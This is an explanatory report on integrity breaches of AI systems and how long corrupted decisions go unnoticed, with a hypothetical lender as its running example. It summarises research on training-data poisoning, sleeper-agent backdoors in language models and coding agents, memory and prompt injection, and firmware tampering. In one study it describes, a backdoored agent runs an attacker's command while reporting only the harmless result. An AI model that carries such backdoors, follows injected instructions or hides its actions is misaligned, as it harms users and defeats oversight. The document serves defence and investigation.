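# Data breaches involving AI systems: why corrupted decisions can go unnoticed for months, and what they cost

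## How a compromised AI system differs from an ordinary data breach

A data breach is a security failure that exposes, changes or destroys information that an organisation was supposed to protect. Information security aims to protect confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody has changed the data without permission) and availability (the data and systems work when people need them). The theft most people picture, such as someone copying a customer list, is a breach of confidentiality. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply the same three categories to AI. For an AI system, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the model, its training data or the computers that train and run it. They judge that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Outages get attention because they cost a company revenue at once, and the research institute RAND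 has already published a detailed study on defending models against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for tampering.

Definitions differ on whether altering data counts as a "breach". European privacy law includes it, and the European Data Protection Board's guidance page *Personal data breaches* lists alteration alongside destruction, loss and unauthorised disclosure. European regulators have called this an "integrity breach" since a 2014 opinion, according to guidelines reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*. A US federal purchasing rule, *1239.7101 Definitions*, also includes modification. The telecommunications company Verizon, which publishes a widely used annual count of breaches, has a narrower definition. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Verizon's 2025 report reserves "breach" for confirmed disclosure to an unauthorised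 party and calls other compromises "incidents". Verizon would therefore not count it as a breach if an intruder rewrote a bank's customer records without copying anything, although European law would.

An integrity breach is a security incident in which someone alters data or a system, rather than copying the data or making either unavailable. In an AI system, this can cause a corrupted decision, which is an output that is wrong because someone altered the system's data, model, memory or instructions. A model's ordinary mistakes, even serious ones, are not corrupted decisions.

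### What an intruder can alter

An AI system has several parts that shape its output, and an intruder may need to reach only one of them.

- Training data is the set of examples a model learns from. Putting false or manipulated examples into it is data poisoning.
- Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Someone who can change the weights, or the data behind them, can plant a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.
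- A retrieval store is the collection of documents that a system searches and reads before it answers.
- Agent memory belongs to AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending a payment as well as producing text. It consists of notes that the agent saves from one session and uses in later ones.
- Instructions include the system prompt, the standing text in which the operator sets out how the model should behave. Outsiders can add instructions of their own through prompt injection, which means hiding them in text that the system reads and then follows.
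- Connected tools are the programs and outside data feeds that the system calls on, for instance a payment service or a credit bureau's database.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists several of these separately, including memory injection, tampering with an agent's profile, knowledge-base poisoning and corrupted third-party data. The distinctions matter because investigators often cannot tell from the symptoms which part has changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial advisory firm whose AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product over several weeks, then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, a prompt injection, an update to the model or weak permissions on the payment tool.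 The firm can examine its own logs, prompts and documents, but if it rents the model from another company, only that company can test whether poisoned training data was the cause.

### Three different events with one name

An "AI breach" can mean that data leaked from an AI product. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) recounts how, in early 2026, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three Sears Home Services databases without passwords. They held 3.7 million transcripts of customers' chats with the company's AI assistants and 1.4 million audio recordings. This was a familiar failure of confidentiality, and recording every conversation made it larger.

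People also use the same phrase for attacks in which criminals use AI as a tool. IBM (2026) reported that one in four malicious breaches in its annual survey were "AI-enabled", mostly through deepfake impersonation and malware. The victim of such an attack may not have any AI systems of its own.

The same break-in that leaks an AI system's data can also let an intruder corrupt its decisions, which is a separate problem. On February 28, 2026, an autonomous AI agent built by the security company CodeWall used a well-known kind of database flaw to get into Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, in under two hours. The agent could read 46.5 million chat messages. It could also write to the database, which held 95 of the system prompts that govern how Lilli answers the firm's consultants. This was a test, and McKinsey reported no evidence that anyone else had reached client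 data. But a hostile intruder with the same access could have copied the messages, quietly changed the advice Lilli gave, or done both.

Statistics often count data leaks and corrupted decisions together. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), for example, counts any attack on AI models or applications as an "AI-related breach". That category includes both prompt injection and model inversion, which reconstructs private training data from a model's outputs and is in effect a leak. A figure for "AI breaches" therefore doesn't count only corrupted decisions.

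### One lender, two intrusions

Suppose a lender uses a model that approves 1,000 loans a day, and retrains it once a month on records of which past borrowers repaid. An intruder gets into the lender's database and copies the customer table, including names, incomes and account numbers. Days later, the intruder returns and edits the repayment records so that a group of borrowers who defaulted (say, self-employed people in one region with short credit histories) appear to have paid in full. At the next retraining, the model learns to rate such people as good risks and starts to approve similar applicants, including any accomplices the intruder sends.

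The lender is invented. *Outsourced Intelligence*, a commentary from February 2026, reported no publicly confirmed case of a vendor's credit-scoring model secretly approving fraudulent loans, though it added that limited visibility might partly explain the absence. The method is well documented in research. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards institute NIST, describes "subpopulation" poisoning, in which false examples about people who share a few features change a model's output for everyone who shares them. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model but needs more false examples for a larger group.

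If the lender keeps logs, both of the intruder's acts leave traces in the database. Each shows an unfamiliar login, followed by one very large query when the intruder copied the customer table, or a run of edits when the intruder altered records. Copying the table changed nothing in the lender's systems, but retraining on the edited records creates a new model file. A check for unauthorised changes to that file will find none, because the lender's own staff produced it on schedule with approved software. The remaining sign is a shift in who gets a loan, which someone then has to distinguish from drift, the innocent change in a model's accuracy that occurs when the world or its users change.

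Organisations often learn that their data has been stolen because the thief demands a ransom or offers the data for sale where police and researchers can see it. In the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, an outside party was the first to alert the victim in 34% of cases and the attacker in another 14%. The victims found the rest themselves. Those figures may not apply to the edited repayment records, because an intruder who profits from bad loans wants to stay hidden and a borrower who got a loan he should not have got is unlikely to complain. That leaves the lender's own staff to notice the problem, probably the people who monitor loan performance. They may not work closely with the security team, and when defaults rise they will first suspect the economy. The detection delay is the time from the first corrupted decision until the organisation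 recognises a problem.

Counting the rows in the copied table gives the scope of that breach, but working out how many loans were affected takes more work. The altered model approves about 30,000 loans in the 30 days after the retraining. If the false records changed the answer in 2% of those cases (a figure chosen only for illustration), 600 of the approvals are corrupted decisions and the other 29,400 loans would have been approved anyway. Nothing in a loan file shows which group it belongs to, so the lender has to build a clean model and run the same applications through it to see which ones it would have refused.

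Shutting the intruder out ends the copying, although customers stay exposed for as long as the copy exists. The bad lending continues, because the model still approves the wrong people and is retrained on the false records every month. Even after the lender corrects the records, the model does not change until the next retraining, which could be a month and another 30,000 approvals away. Loans already made will continue to default after the retraining.

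Copied data can be harder to put right than altered data. After a table is copied, the lender can close the security hole, warn its customers and help them change account numbers, but it cannot make the data secret again. It can, in principle, reverse an alteration by restoring the repayment records from a backup, replacing the model and then reviewing the loans it granted in the meantime. The review will probably take the longest.

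### How much of this is new

The lawyer Michael Gold has set out the case that such incidents need a new way of thinking. Gold (2026), in *A new day has dawned*, published by Reuters Legal News in July, calls a breach of this sort "a categorically different type of incident". In a conventional breach, he writes, investigators ask who got access to what, when, and what they took, and the evidence is definite because a log entry either exists or does not. With a poisoned model they have to ask what the attacker altered and how the alteration spread through what the model learned. The tampering may have happened weeks or months before anyone saw odd behaviour. The evidence is statistical, since the outputs shift in subtle ways that resemble drift. And the scope is unclear, because a model can make flawed decisions about thousands of people without the compromise of any single record. (Gold also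 contrasts ordinary theft with the reconstruction of a model from thousands of legitimate-looking queries, but that is a form of copying, and he has a separate argument about notification law.)

Gold compares stealing data from an ordinary system with altering an AI system, which changes two things at once. A fairer test would compare altering an AI system with altering an ordinary one. Most of what Gold describes can also happen with an ordinary database. Suppose the lender had no AI and someone edited the table of interest rates its billing software uses. Investigators would ask what the intruder had altered. Thousands of customers would get wrong bills even though no data had been stolen, and months might pass before one of them checked the arithmetic.

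His estimate of "weeks or months" is plausible, but he offers no case or measurement to support it. Ordinary intruders also go unnoticed for a time, with a median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

The point about statistical evidence applies to the model, but much less to the data used to train it. *FALC* (2026), a proposed life-cycle model for AI forensics, has investigators of data poisoning ask what the data looked like before and after the change and how someone transformed it. A lender that keeps dated copies of its repayment table can answer by comparing them row by row, and the answer will be as definite as any log entry. The evidence becomes statistical when no earlier copy exists, or when the lender has to show how the edits affected its decisions. *Outsourced Intelligence* illustrates the difficulty with a system that approved 87% of applications one quarter and 79%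 the next. A weaker economy, a different mix of applicants or an attacker could cause that drop.

An alteration is harder to undo in a learned model than in ordinary software. With the billing software, the lender can restore the correct interest rate and recalculate every bill exactly. A model has no single entry to correct. Training typically goes through the records many times, adjusting the weights slightly each time to reduce the model's errors, so a false record has a small effect on many weights that accurate records have also shaped. Deleting the false record from the table afterwards does not change a model that has already learned from it. Banerjee and Aarne note that security tools can flag a changed piece of code in ordinary software, while poisoned examples become embedded in a model's learned behaviour. The alteration also affects applicants who have never borrowed from the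 lender before but resemble the people in the edited rows.

The lender therefore has to repair or replace the model as a whole. For backdoors, Vassilev and colleagues list retraining, fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and pruning (removing parts of the network). If the lender saved last month's model, it can go back to that version, provided it knows the tampering came later. The damage is also harder to count exactly. Training often involves some randomness, so two models trained on the same clean records may disagree about borderline applicants, and the 600 bad loans in the example become an estimate with a margin of error. Vassilev and colleagues also describe "poison forensics", a technique that may let the lender trace an attack discovered in use back to the training examples responsible.

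None of this applies to changes that don't go through training. Gold's phrase "categorically different" fits poisoned training data far better than it fits a rewritten prompt, a planted document or a false note in an agent's memory, because someone can find, read and delete those. If CodeWall's agent had rewritten Lilli's 95 system prompts, McKinsey could have compared each one with a saved copy and restored the original text, provided it had kept copies.

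## Where corruption can enter an AI system and how long it lasts

An alteration keeps corrupting decisions until someone replaces the part of the system that holds it, either deliberately or during routine maintenance. A restart may remove a change that exists only in a computer's working memory. A planted document affects decisions until someone deletes it. A false pattern that a model has learned stays in its weights until the organisation retrains or replaces the model. These durations indicate how long the harm could last if nobody noticed, but not how long people usually take to notice.

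Defenders can list the places where corruption can enter in the order that engineers build a system: first the data, then any models from outside, then the instructions, documents and notes that the running system reads, and last the computers it runs on.

### Training and fine-tuning data

A predictive model like the invented lender's learns in one stage, from the company's own records, while large language models learn in several. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant or agent, partly by fine-tuning it on smaller sets of chosen examples. The access an attacker needs therefore varies widely. Corrupting the lender's model requires write access to its database. Corrupting a pretraining dataset may only require putting pages on the web where a developer's crawler will collect them. To corrupt fine-tuning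 data, an attacker could contribute to a shared dataset or work for a contractor who supplies examples.

The simplest way to poison training data is to mislabel examples. The intruder who marked defaulted loans as repaid did this, and an auditor who checked those rows against bank statements would see that the labels were false.

Poisoned examples can also carry correct labels, a method researchers call "clean-label" poisoning. Suppose a group of accomplices takes out dozens of small loans from the lender, writes their employer's name in the same unusual format on every application, and repays every loan on time. The records are all true, and the model learns to associate the format with repayment. The accomplices then use the format when they apply for large loans they don't intend to repay. They never break into anything, and comparing the table with an older copy would reveal no edits.

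The unusual format is a trigger, so the accomplices have also planted a backdoor. Applicants who don't use the format get the same answers as before, so the lender's accuracy figures barely change. Attackers can also build backdoors from mislabelled examples. Without a trigger, mislabelled examples are somewhat easier to notice because they affect everyone in the targeted group, but if the group is small, the errors still barely change the average accuracy.

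A dormant backdoor also complicates any claim about how long corruption lasted, because a model can be corrupted long before it makes a corrupted decision. Detection delay is counted from the first such decision. If the accomplices wait a year before they use the format, the lender's model has been corrupted for that whole year, but the detection delay has not yet started.

Researchers used to measure poison mainly as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because an attacker would need more poisoned documents to make up 0.1% of a bigger dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.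 They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with an ordinary passage, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The attack worked on every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this did not weaken the attack. For that model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016% of its training text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

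Unlike a corrupted decision, though, gibberish is obvious to anyone who sees it. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. Souly and colleagues also assumed that the 250 documents would reach the training set. That seems feasible, since they cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia.

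A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined post-training with a much more harmful behaviour. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker chose.

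The backdoor survived. When the researchers gave the largest agent requests containing the trigger, 92.7% of the requests led to the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. Counting any success in 32 attempts gives a high figure, since a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the same result if all the requests were equally vulnerable. But an attacker whose trigger turns up in thousands of sessions may need only one success. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples on one set of prompts and never on another, and they scored about as well as clean agents on tests of ability.

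The trigger behind the 92.7% figure was a folder path containing a particular company's name. The rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was an odd string of characters, which the attacker has to plant somewhere the agent will read it. The folder path is more worrying because the victim's own files set it off.

None of this shows that 250 documents could do the same. A rate of 0.1% means 100 million poisoned tokens, some 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. Hu and colleagues found that the attack on their largest model still worked some of the time at a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the number in the 250 documents. Success also rose with model size in every configuration they tried. But their largest model had 4 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and it isn't known whether the trend continues in commercial models.

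An attacker can also teach a model something false without using a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers use to train language models. The researchers replaced some of the text about selected medical concepts with misinformation and left other concepts unchanged as controls. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors, but they still matched clean models on the public tests that developers use for medical AI. A hospital that chose its model by test score would therefore miss the problem, though a clinician who asked about one of the poisoned subjects might notice an error.

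For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, researchers altered their own copy of The Pile dataset and judged what the models wrote, so the study did not measure how easily an outsider could plant false text or whether patients would be harmed. Its supplement shows that most of the medical content in The Pile comes from PubMed's collections of biomedical research. Planting false text there is presumably harder than on an open website. Names of specific medications are among the rarest terms, so a few false pages could make up a larger share of the training text about one drug than of the text about high blood pressure.

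Poisoned examples may go unnoticed in a fine-tuning set, even though it is much smaller than a pretraining set and people could in principle read it. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, one recent attack needed as few as 90 poisoned examples, all of which passed anomaly scans as ordinary text. An organisation that buys training examples from a contractor could take in 90 bad ones without noticing any change in volume.

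As with the lender's model, the effect of poisoned text lasts until the developer retrains on clean data, which is slow and expensive for a large language model, or the user switches to another model. Additional safety training does not reliably remove the effect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried a range of methods and failed to remove its backdoors.

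### Models obtained from others

Most organisations rent a language model or download a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) rather than train one from scratch, and many then adapt it to their own work. An attacker can therefore publish a corrupted component for the victim to download, without breaking into the victim's systems. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) groups checkpoints, training datasets, prompt templates and software packages into one supply chain, and classifies attacks on it as persistent because the corruption becomes part of the deployed system.

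*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared three places where an attacker could enter that chain. The test agents either browsed websites or used a company's internal tools to serve its customers, and the attacker's backdoor made them send private information to an outside server.

An attacker who can add examples directly to the fine-tuning data needs very few. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* suggests that an attacker might do this by contributing to an open dataset that developers trust. With 100 poisoned examples in a set of about 4,000, the customer-service agent leaked data in 97% of test tasks. The threshold was sharp, as 40 examples had no effect and 80 had almost none. The web-browsing agent, trained on 45,000 examples, leaked data in 99% of tasks with 454 poisoned examples, and the effect first appeared at around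 225.

The attacker can instead publish a model that already contains the backdoor and wait for others to build on it. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned such models on thousands of clean examples, but the customer-service agent still leaked data in more than 90% of tasks and the web agent in all of them. However, malicious examples had made up half of the data used to train one starting model and a quarter of the data for the other. A more lightly poisoned model might recover more easily.

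In the third route, environment poisoning, the attacker needs no access to the data or the model. Developers often record a strong model carrying out tasks on websites, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. If one of those websites contains a prompt injection, the strong model may follow it, and the cheaper model is then trained to do the same. An injection that would normally affect one session thus becomes part of the cheaper model's weights. After this training, the injected text worked on the cheaper models in 100% of customer-service tasks, up from 17%, and in 92% of web tasks, up from 41%.

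The poisoning did not show up in task scores. Agents trained on directly poisoned data completed about as many tasks as those trained on clean data. In the environment-poisoning test, fine-tuning raised the customer-service agent's success rate from 23% to 44%. Most of that gain presumably came from the good examples in the data, but a developer would see only an improvement.

Corruption is more dangerous in coding agents because they run commands on a programmer's own machine. In *Kerkoporta*, a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two open models and ran them in three popular coding tools. They first fine-tuned the models on recorded coding sessions in which a trigger, placed in material the agent reads while working, leads to a malicious command. They included matching sessions without the trigger to teach the models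 to behave normally the rest of the time. The fine-tuning made the models worse at coding, which might have deterred users, so the researchers added a round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for solving them. This restored most or all of the lost skill and left the backdoor in place.

The attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of trials. Some of the backdoored models scored higher than the clean ones on standard tests, which would give people a reason to download them. In one illustration, a user asks the agent to find unfinished items in code. The agent runs the attacker's command along with the search and reports only the search results.

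Syros and colleagues also found that the backdoor depended on training these models to mention the trigger in the reasoning they write out before acting. When the researchers left those mentions out of the training, the attack almost never worked. An organisation that stores its agents' reasoning and commands as well as their final replies would therefore have a written trace of the attack, at least until attackers find a way to make the backdoor work without mentioning the trigger.

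The two-stage method suits an attacker who controls the whole training process and publishes a finished checkpoint, because someone who only contributes data can't add the repair stage. But Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft's security teams, warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets, as well as poisoned checkpoints, can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

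An attacker who can change a model's stored weights does not need to interfere with its training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how researchers turned a capable agent into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units of computation that make up a model. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that they chose neurons that are rarely active and repurposed them to recognise a trigger, such as a change of date, and force the agent to output a command. A stolen account, a compromised development pipeline or a breach of the storage system could give an intruder this access, so companies that build their own models are also exposed. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

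An attacker can also plant false facts by editing a model's weights. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, a 2024 study, researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert incorrect biomedical facts. They tested this with 1,025 such facts and found that performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same.

Direct edits to a model's weights file are easier to trace than poisoned training data, which a file check misses. An intruder who edits the file changes it when nobody should be touching it, and its digital fingerprint (a short code computed from the file's contents) no longer matches the one on record. The organisation can then restore the original if it kept a copy. This check is less useful for a downloaded model, because a matching fingerprint proves only that the file is the one the publisher released, and the publisher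 may be the attacker.

### Instructions, documents and memory

A running AI system reads a lot of text that is separate from its weights, and an attacker can change that text without knowing any machine learning.

System prompts are the most powerful target because they apply to every conversation. Altering one requires write access to where the operator stores it, which CodeWall's agent obtained at McKinsey, or control of a source the operator copies from. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* gives the example of a shared repository of prompt templates. Compromising it would pass hidden instructions to every agent that adopts a template. A changed prompt takes effect at the next request. Users don't normally see the system prompt, so they can't check it for changes, and an answer that follows a bad instruction can read as well as one that follows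 a good instruction. Restoring the old text ends the effect for new conversations.

A document planted in a retrieval store affects only some answers, because the system gives the model just the few passages that best match each question. Suppose an insurer's assistant draws on 20,000 documents, and someone adds one that gives the wrong deadline for flood claims. A customer who asks about flood claims gets the false deadline, perhaps with a link to the document as proof, while one who asks about car insurance gets a correct answer because the search never returns the planted page. The model itself is unchanged and would pass any test that did not include a question about flood claims.

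An attacker needs to be able to add a document that the system searches. Depending on the system, that could be any employee who can edit the company wiki, a supplier whose manuals the system imports automatically, or, if the assistant searches the web, anyone. Deleting the document usually ends the effect, but many systems search an index, which is a processed copy of the documents, and the planted passage can remain there until the system next rebuilds it. The damage is much easier to work out than with a poisoned model. If the insurer logs which passages the system retrieved for each answer, it can list every customer who received the false deadline.

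A prompt injection in a web page normally stops affecting an agent when the session ends. But if the injected text gets the agent to save a note in its memory, the note can affect later sessions too. In 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using this method to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. The instructions can be hidden in material the assistant reads, or they can arrive through a link that opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in. Most major assistants support such links, so a single click is enough for the assistant to process the instruction.

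Someone can plant a note in an assistant's memory without breaking into anything, and the result is hard to recognise. If the note says that a certain firm is a trusted source, the assistant's later recommendation of that firm looks like any other. The provider's own tests won't detect the change, because it affects only one person's assistant and the tests run without that person's notes. The note stays until the user or the provider deletes it, and many users probably never look at what their assistant has saved.

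Some experimental coding agents rewrite their own tools and instructions, keeping the versions that score best on a set of practice tasks. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), researchers poisoned the practice tasks, and the best-scoring agent then inserted a hidden route for leaking data into 12 of 30 solutions to new, harmless tasks. The effect was unreliable. Neither of the two models tested developed a tool that added the backdoor by default, and in some runs the agents worked out that a missing backdoor was lowering their scores but did not turn this into a general rule. If an agent does become contaminated, returning to an earlier version should undo it.

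Attackers can also interfere with the connections between these parts. Many organisations route requests through an AI gateway, a program that sits between their applications and the models and holds the passwords for both. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines real attacks on exposed gateways, in which intruders harvested credentials, set up lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. Such an intruder could also change a prompt on its way to the model, or an answer on its way back, without leaving a trace in the model, the documents or the memory. The interference would stop once the defender removed the intruder and restored the gateway's settings. Corruption can also enter through an outside data feed, such as a credit bureau's, but then the supplier has to correct it, and the customer may not hear about it.

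### Firmware and host software

A model must be loaded into a computer's memory before it can run, and whoever controls that computer can then change the model's numbers. The security firm Eclypsium published a report on this in October 2026. According to Geller's (2026) summary, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, a running model depends on layers of software, firmware (low-level software built into a hardware component), memory controllers and management processors, and an intruder could use any of these to bias the results. The easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers. Eclypsium suggests that a subtle change could, for example, make a coding model more likely to write software with weak security checks.

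Ordinary use would look normal for the same reasons as with edited weights, but here the usual file check would also miss the corruption, because the model file on disk is unchanged and its fingerprint still matches. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), a demonstration with the chip maker NVIDIA showed how such a compromise could affect a model and its reasoning while remaining undetected by traditional security controls.

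A change that exists only in memory disappears when the machine restarts and reloads the weights from the file. But if the intruder has altered a driver, the driver can make the same change after every restart until someone reinstalls the software. Altered firmware can survive even a reinstall, because reinstalling an operating system generally doesn't replace the firmware.

Eclypsium sells firmware and hardware protection, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its demonstration does not show that criminals are using the attack. The attack also requires deep control of the host, and an intruder with that access could often get the same result more easily by editing a prompt. The risk probably matters most to organisations whose models run on someone else's machines, since they can't inspect the firmware themselves.

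### How long each change lasts

Corruption can spread from one part of a system to another that is harder to clean. Suppose someone plants a false document in the insurer's retrieval store on a Monday. On Tuesday an agent reads it and saves the wrong deadline in its memory. On Wednesday an employee finds the document and deletes it, but the agent keeps using its note. At the end of the month the insurer fine-tunes a new model on the agent's recent conversations, and the wrong deadline may now be in the model's weights too. Saving notes and fine-tuning on recent conversations are routine, and the employee had good reason to think that deleting the document had fixed the problem. The durations below apply only to the original change, so a defender also has to check what has read from the altered part since.

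| Entry point | Access an attacker needs | When the effect ends | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own training records | Write access to the database, or the ability to submit genuine-looking records | Retraining on corrected data | Dated copies of the dataset and a log of edits. For true but manipulated records, only an unusual pattern |
| Public web text used in pretraining | Ability to publish or edit web pages | Retraining by the developer, or a change of model | The developer's archived training data |
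| Fine-tuning examples | A role as contributor or contractor, or control of a website where a model records examples | Retraining from a clean starting model | The source and date of each example, with the recorded sessions |
| Downloaded model | Ability to publish a model that others adopt | Replacement of the model. Further fine-tuning may not be enough | Logs of the agent's commands and reasoning, and a comparison with the original base model |
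| Stored weights file | Write access to storage or the development pipeline | Restoration of the original file | A changed file fingerprint and storage access logs |
| System prompt or template | Write access to settings, or control of a shared template | Restoration of the earlier text | Version history of the prompt |
| Retrieval store | Ability to add or edit a document | Deletion of the document and a rebuild of the index | Document history and a log of the passages behind each answer |
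| Agent memory | One click by the user, or hidden text that the agent reads | Deletion of the note | The saved notes, with the date and source of each |
| Gateway or outside data feed | Control of the gateway or of the supplier's data | Removal of the intruder, or a correction by the supplier | Copies of requests and answers from both ends of the connection |
| Model in working memory | Deep control of the host machine | Restart, unless altered software repeats the change | Host security logs. The model file will look normal |
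| Drivers and firmware | Deep control of the host machine, or of a component before delivery | Reinstallation of the driver or firmware | Comparison with the manufacturer's versions |

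## Why corrupted decisions go unnoticed, and how to estimate the delay

A planted document could mislead an insurer's customers for years, or a customer could point out the mistake the same day. The delay depends largely on how soon anyone learns whether a decision was right, and on how many wrong decisions it takes before they stand out from the system's ordinary errors.

The time from an alteration to its discovery has up to four parts.

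- Dormancy is the time before the alteration corrupts any decision, for instance while a backdoor waits for its trigger.
- The outcome delay is the time between a decision and the event that shows whether it was right, such as a missed loan payment.
- Accumulation is the time it takes to collect enough wrong decisions to rule out chance.
- Diagnosis is the time staff spend ruling out innocent explanations, such as drift or a software bug.

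Detection delay covers the last three parts. It includes diagnosis because staff who are still looking for an innocent cause have not yet recognised the problem. Nobody can estimate dormancy from data, since the attacker chooses how long it lasts, but the other parts are easier to estimate.

### How long outcomes take

For a loan, the wait depends on what counts as a default. Under the UK banking rules in *Capital Requirements*, a borrower is in default once a material payment is more than 90 days late, or sooner if the bank thinks the borrower is unlikely to pay. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), banks that use their own risk models may be able to wait 180 days before treating a retail loan as in default. Ninety days is close to the minimum wait, because the count starts at a missed payment and the first payment is usually due some weeks after the loan.

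Many borrowers who default make some payments first. Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide for credit unions and other small UK lenders, gives 12 to 18 months as the usual period for judging a model that scores loan applications. A lender can get an earlier indication by counting borrowers who miss two payments within six months, which the guide suggests as a stand-in for default within a year.

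Card fraud comes to light faster. Customers report charges they did not make within days or weeks, according to Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). Confirming that a payment was genuine takes longer, because the customer might still complain. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* lists a 120-day limit for fraud disputes. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) likewise reports that fraud labels arrive quickly, while most "genuine" labels arrive only when a fixed period ends. If someone corrupted a fraud model so that it approved stolen cards, the first evidence would probably arrive within weeks.

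The delay varies most in medicine. A laboratory result can confirm or refute some diagnoses within days, but Solozobov reports that outcomes for clinical prediction models can lag by months or years. If a model estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack over the next five years, nobody can fully check its low-risk predictions until those five years have passed.

US bank regulators expect banks to compare a model's outputs with what later happened, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no timetable. It also doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents.

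### What monitoring can show before the outcomes arrive

An organisation can monitor the data that goes into its model while it waits for the true outcomes. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 transactions, introducing artificial changes and hiding the true outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The monitoring caught every change that altered the mix of transactions. It missed a change that altered which transactions were fraudulent but not how they looked, and no method that examines only the inputs could have caught it.

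Monitoring the model's inputs would not help the hypothetical lender either, because the same kinds of people apply for loans after the intruder edits the repayment records. Only the model's scores change. The lender can monitor those scores without waiting to see whether borrowers repay, and many lenders do so with the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the distribution of scores has moved from a reference period. Fair4All Finance notes that, by convention, a PSI of 10% is a moderate warning and 25% a severe one.

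The shift in the lender's case is far too small to reach either level. In the original example, 20 of the 1,000 loans approved each day were corrupted decisions. If 2,000 people apply each day, the corruption raises the approval rate from 49% to 50%. A PSI calculated from just the approved and refused shares is about 0.04%, which is 1/250 of the level for a moderate warning.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that old outcomes alone cannot guarantee a model's current error rate. Two banks could have the same inputs, scores and outcomes so far, while the automatic decisions still awaiting outcomes are all right at one bank and all wrong at the other. No calculation from today's data can tell the banks apart without an assumption about how quickly errors can change.

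Deng's method makes that assumption explicit. It adds a safety margin to the error rate measured in random audits, and the margin grows with the age of the evidence. If a bank assumes that its error rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points a day, evidence with an average age of 90 days needs a margin of 0.9 points. This margin is reasonable for gradual drift but protects less well against an intruder, who can change the model's behaviour overnight in a single retraining.

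### Decisions that never produce an outcome

When a lender refuses an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) traces the formal statement of this "selective-labels problem" to a 2017 paper. The problem is that if outcomes exist only for the people a system accepts, any evaluation based on those outcomes is systematically biased.

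An intruder could exploit this by making the lender's model refuse good borrowers, for example 20 creditworthy people a day from one region. The lender never learns whether those people would have repaid, so the outcome delay for this kind of corruption never ends. The default rate among approved borrowers stays at its usual level, so the lender can't detect the problem from its main measure of the model's accuracy. The lender loses some business, and the applicants probably assume that their credit was not good enough, because they can't compare their treatment with anyone else's.

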